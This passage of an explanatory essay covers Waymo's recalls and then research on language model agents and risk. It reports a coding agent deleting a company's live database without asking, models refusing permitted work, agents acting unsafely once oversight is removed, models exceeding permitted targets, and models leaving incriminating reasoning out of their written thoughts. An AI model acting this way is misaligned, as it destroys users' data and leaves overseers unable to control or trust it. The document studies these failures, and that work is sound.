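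Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, one of them over cars entering closed freeway lanes. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that this happened eight times between October 1 and November 6. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on November 9. The newspaper says that in the first eight cases the cars did not correctly recognise lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. It does not explain why the June update had failed to prevent this. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

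The other November recall followed a collision in May at a junction where police were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following a signal once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

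A decision model has to include the officer's last signal in its state. If the state holds only what the sensors currently detect, an order to stop is lost when a passing lorry blocks the view of the officer. Uber's software lost information in a similar way when it discarded the pedestrian's past positions.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. In November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the violations under review happened after the company said it had installed the update.

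### What low crash rates leave out

Waymo's overall record looks very good. According to company figures cited in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), its cars have 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo made this comparison itself and has a commercial interest in it.

Even a large error in that comparison would leave a clear advantage. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, a number invented for illustration. Waymo's cars would then have had 180. If the human figure was double the true one, the correct comparison would be 180 against 500, which is still 64 percent fewer.

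A badly modelled rare hazard would hardly affect these numbers. Cruise estimated that its collision fault could cause a serious crash every 10 million to 100 million miles, or between 3 and 30 crashes over 300 million miles. Adding them to the 180 would change the reduction from 82 percent to between 79 and 82 percent. A fleet could therefore have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still respond to one situation in a way that no attentive driver would.

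Even if a certain kind of crash had never happened in those 300 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 100 million miles, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Fewer miles give much weaker evidence. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the same 11-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. In the previous year and a half, its test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents across all locations, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Nothing in that record showed what the software would do when someone crossed the road with a bicycle at night.

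Crash statistics also leave out dangerous events that don't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven entries into closed lanes in October and November, so they would not raise its crash rate. But eleven entries are too few to show that entering closed lanes is safe. At the same confidence level, they are compatible with a collision risk as high as 24 percent per entry.

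None of this shows that human drivers are safer. A human driver started the San Francisco crash and fled, and the operator in Tempe was watching a video. Waymo's figures are a good reason to expect fewer injuries when its cars replace human drivers on the kinds of road the figures cover, but a poor guide to whether its software can handle a closed freeway lane. California's order bars the cars from freeways until Waymo shows that it has fixed this problem, but lets its driverless rides on city streets continue.

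## What language model agents know about risk and what they do

In a language model agent, the model reads the task and the results so far and writes its next step as text. A surrounding program then uses a tool to carry it out, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. Investigators could trace the failures of Uber's and ispace's machines to rules that engineers had written, but most language model agents have no written list of possible outcomes, how likely they are and how bad they would be. Whatever the model has learned about a danger is spread across billions of numbers, and it may or may not influence the next step.

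Language models therefore fail to account for risk in a different way from the sidewalk robot, which has no information about slides if designers delete the slide from its model. A language model can explain in detail why deleting the wrong files is dangerous and then delete them anyway, because nothing forces it to work through the possible outcomes before it acts.

### A database deleted on a guess

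On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions. The volume held the live data, and Railway's system deleted it without requiring confirmation.

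When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It added that its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards and language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. Whatever the cause, nobody had asked the agent to delete a volume, and it did not check with anyone first.

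*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, confirms the main events. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and believed the newer data might be gone, but Railway later recovered all of it. The company's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through the older route that the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

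Invented figures can illustrate how sure the agent needed to be. Suppose that asking Crane would have taken ten minutes and that wiping the live data would lose 1,000 hours of work, or 60,000 minutes. Deleting without asking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 6,000. If an undo option reduces the loss to two hours, the limit rises to 1 in 12. The undo option helps whether or not the agent thinks about the risk. Crane wants protections of this kind, such as tokens with narrow permissions and confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, because a model can ignore written instructions.

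### Knowing, recognising and acting

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured how far knowledge and action come apart. They used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools, so mistakes do no real damage. They ran several agents on its 144 tasks and collected 934 runs. Another language model, acting as judge, found risky actions in 524 of them. After removing duplicates and checking the rest by hand, the researchers had 328 cases, and they made three tests from each:

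- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short description of a situation and an action, and answers whether the action is risky. In one example, a user's disk is nearly full and an agent has deleted files without verifying their importance.
- **Identification.** The model reads the full record of the run, including the user's request and every tool call, and answers the same question.
- **Execution.** The model takes over the run before anything risky has happened and continues the task. A judge model scores its actions for safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

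Across nine models, pass rates were above 98 percent for knowledge, 60 to 88 percent for identification and 5 to 26 percent for execution. The table gives results for seven of the models. Its last two columns show the results of repeating the execution test with extra protection.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety instructions | With a separate check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
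| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The execution figures don't show how often agents do something dangerous in ordinary use, because all 328 cases came from runs that had already gone wrong. The researchers left out the 410 runs in which the judge found nothing risky. The models are also old, dating from 2023 to early 2025.

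Most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures were not near misses, so the strict pass mark matters less than one might expect. Its average safety score was 1.27, which means that its failed runs averaged only about 0.9 out of 3.

The knowledge scores probably overstate what the models know. Every case in the first two tests is risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. The short descriptions also give away much of the answer, since a phrase like "without verifying their importance" names the mistake. Recognising the same mistake in a long record of tool calls is harder, and choosing a safe action without being asked about risk is harder still.

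Tang and colleagues used this gap to make the agents safer. Before the agent acts, a second copy of the same model reviews the proposed action and sends back criticism if it finds a risk. A third copy rewrites the run as a short, general description for the reviewer. In one example about sharing financial data, the reviewer objected to the range of dates when it worked without the description, but to sending sensitive information without the user's consent when it had the description. Averaged over the eight models tested this way, the pass rate was 14 percent with no protection, 45 percent with written safety instructions and 69 percent with this review.

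The agents were about as helpful with the check as with safety instructions alone. But the test contained no harmless tasks, so it can't show how often the reviewer would interrupt them.

### Tasks with no safe way to comply

In *AURA-EVAL*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested for needless caution. They took 157 recorded runs in which the danger arose during ordinary work, without an attacker, and stopped each at a point where risk mattered. The model under test then wrote its next thought and action. The researchers edited the runs to make 1,249 test items. Most edits aim to change a single feature, such as how many people the action affects, whether anyone can review it first, or whether it is reversible. In one case, the user wants a computer to shut down at midnight, and the edit changes the program running on it from a video editor to an intensive care monitor.

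They also wrote paired versions of many scenarios. Let $F$ be the set of actions that do what the user asked, and $S$ the set of actions that avoid the danger. In a *safe-path* scenario the two sets overlap, so the agent can do the task safely. In a *no-safe-path* scenario

$$F \cap S = \varnothing,$$

and the agent has to warn, ask, refuse or suggest something else. These are the shares of unsafe actions:

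| Models | Safe path exists | No safe path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All twenty models had a higher unsafe rate when there was no safe way to complete the task. When a safe way exists, an agent may take it just by trying to do the job well, without considering the danger. Scenarios with no safe way are a better test of risk awareness because the agent has to put avoiding harm ahead of completing the task.

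The frontier models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely refused when they could do the task safely. When they couldn't, they most often proposed an alternative. Some open-weight models with extra safety training refused more often than other open-weight models, even when a safe path existed. Like robust planners that guard against too much, they did less useful work because of their caution.

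When the researchers removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 originally safe responses became unsafe. Increasing the number of people affected reversed only 14 of 78. An agent has more reason to be careful when nobody can catch its mistake. Some of the reversals after oversight was removed are debatable, though. In one scenario, models asked before sharing customers' personal data outside the company, but shared it once the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. A model might reasonably treat advance approval as permission.

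Shang and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that models wrote before acting. Unsafe actions most often happened when a model's reasoning did not recognise the risk and the model then did what the user had asked. This fits Tang and colleagues' results if models can usually find a risk when asked about it but often don't consider it unprompted. But even when Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model, spelled out the harm that might follow, about half of its actions were still unsafe.

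A panel of three language models judged the actions. In a validation sample that deliberately included disputed cases, a larger panel agreed with human annotators about safety in 66 of 84 cases. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain a gap that appears in every model. The test covers only the next action, so it doesn't show how often an agent would correct itself, or make things worse, later in a task.

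### Beliefs and costs pulled apart

A model that notices a risk still has to weigh it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this step with choices that have one correct answer once the model has stated a probability. Acting costs $c_{\text{FP}}$ if the event doesn't happen, and holding back costs $c_{\text{FN}}$ if it does. With probability $p$ for the event, acting has the lower expected cost when

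$$p > p^\star = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}.$$

In one case, a model must decide whether to support a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support when the probability of dropping out is above $100/1{,}100 \approx 0.09$. If it estimates that probability at 30 percent, offering support has an expected cost of $0.7 \times 100 = 70$, compared with $0.3 \times 1{,}000 = 300$ for doing nothing.

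The researchers took 200 cases from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine and finance. They first asked each model five times for a probability, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they presented the same evidence with costs and asked for a probability and a decision. They used five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them, for example as an insurance purchase or a bet.

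The six models were small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When they answered directly, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Choosing at random would contradict it half the time. Mentioning costs also changed the probabilities they gave, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation, even though the evidence was the same. Writing out the reasoning reduced contradictory decisions to 5 to 8 percent for three of the larger models, but reduced them much less for the others.

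Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on their own original probabilities and the decisions that followed from them. After training with written calculations, three models made contradictory decisions less than 2 percent of the time on kinds of description that appeared in the training data. But they had partly learned to handle particular wordings, and on kinds of description missing from that data, three of the trained models did worse than their untrained versions did when asked to reason step by step.

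In a further test, an irrelevant sentence replaced at least one of the costs in half the problems. A model should then report that it can't decide. Answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50 percent. Training raised accuracy to at least 93 percent for five of the six models. The best system used one trained model to check whether the costs were complete and another to make the decision. For five of the six models, it got the whole task right 88 to 99 percent of the time.

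These results concern small models, and Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which frontier models were fairly coherent. But even a coherent agent can misjudge risk, like a sidewalk robot that drives fast because it puts the chance of a slide at zero.

### Learning when to ask first

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, gave agents something closer to an explicit decision model. They worked in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. At each of 1,036 decision points they copied the environment, made the agent try every permitted type of action, and let it finish the task from there. The types were asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. This produced 3,115 outcomes, each with the score

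$$y = s - \lambda c - \eta r,$$

where $s$ measures success, $c$ is the cost of the interaction, and $r$ is 1 if the agent made an irreversible change without the required authorisation and 0 otherwise.

SURE-Act, a controller trained on these outcomes, predicts the three quantities and chooses the type of action with the best score. The agent then fills in the details. If the controller makes the same choice three times in a row, it returns control to the agent for the rest of the task.

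The controller raised the benchmark score on 89 groups of tasks it had not seen, by 0.058 for an agent with 4 billion parameters, 0.022 for one with 8 billion and 0.025 for one with 14 billion. For the two smaller agents, the gain is within the margin of error across task groups. The controller had to return control to the agent for the method to work. When it kept control on the development tasks, it overrode the agent at 93 percent of decision points and lowered the score by 0.071.

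The controller did not make the agents safer. Unauthorised irreversible changes increased in every evaluation of the final system for which figures are given, and Liu and colleagues call their finding "a task-competence result and not a safety one". The low weight on critical errors, $\eta$, may be part of the reason. The reported training settings use $\lambda = \eta = 1$, so a critical error subtracts only as much from the score as one successful task adds. Suppose a cautious action has a 60 percent chance of success and a 3 percent chance of a critical error, while a bolder one has a 65 percent chance of success and a 7 percent chance of a critical error. At equal interaction cost, the cautious action scores 0.57 and the bolder one 0.58. With $\eta = 10$, they would score 0.30 and −0.05.

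The training data were also noisy. When the researchers repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A controller trained on a single trial of each action will learn some chance differences between actions as well as real ones.

### Attitudes to risk at the poker table

Two agents with the same beliefs may differ in how much risk they accept. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for stable differences of this kind by having six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which two players place forced bets, called blinds, before each hand. They recorded how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared.

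Each model first played against copies of itself for thirty sessions of 100 hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18 to 23 percent of hands, and GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. When the six models played one another, four kept roughly the same style of play, while GPT-5.4 played more boldly and Gemini more cautiously.

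The researchers then raised the larger blind in three steps from 10 chips to 200, while players still started with 1,000. Claude's rate of entering hands fell by almost 5 percentage points per step, and Gemini's hardly changed. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising. Most models also entered fewer hands when they alone started with 500 or 100 chips, but Gemini's play again changed little.

The habits look stable, but the evidence doesn't show that they are attitudes to risk. A model may enter many hands because it overestimates its cards, and unlike Yamin and colleagues' test, the poker study doesn't separate such mistaken beliefs from preferences. Playing fewer hands as the blinds rise isn't always more cautious either, because folding also loses chips. If the smaller blind is half the larger one, a player at a six-seat table who always folds loses an average of 2.5 chips per hand at the lowest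 blind level and 50 at the highest. The models were also told that no real money was involved, so their habits may not carry over to decisions with real consequences.

### Newer models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

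That is a large improvement on a kind of failure OpenAI already knew about, since an earlier incident had prompted the test. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. In a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Anthropic found that its June 2026 model, Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the model is aware these actions are transgressive as it takes them. This is more direct evidence of a gap between knowledge and action than Tang and colleagues had, because they tested the two separately.

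It also complicates Shang and colleagues' finding about written reasoning. A model that doesn't mention a risk may have missed it, or recognized it and gone ahead anyway. A reminder or a separate check could help in the first case, but the second needs different training or tighter permissions. It is getting harder to distinguish the two cases by reading the model's reasoning, since OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there.
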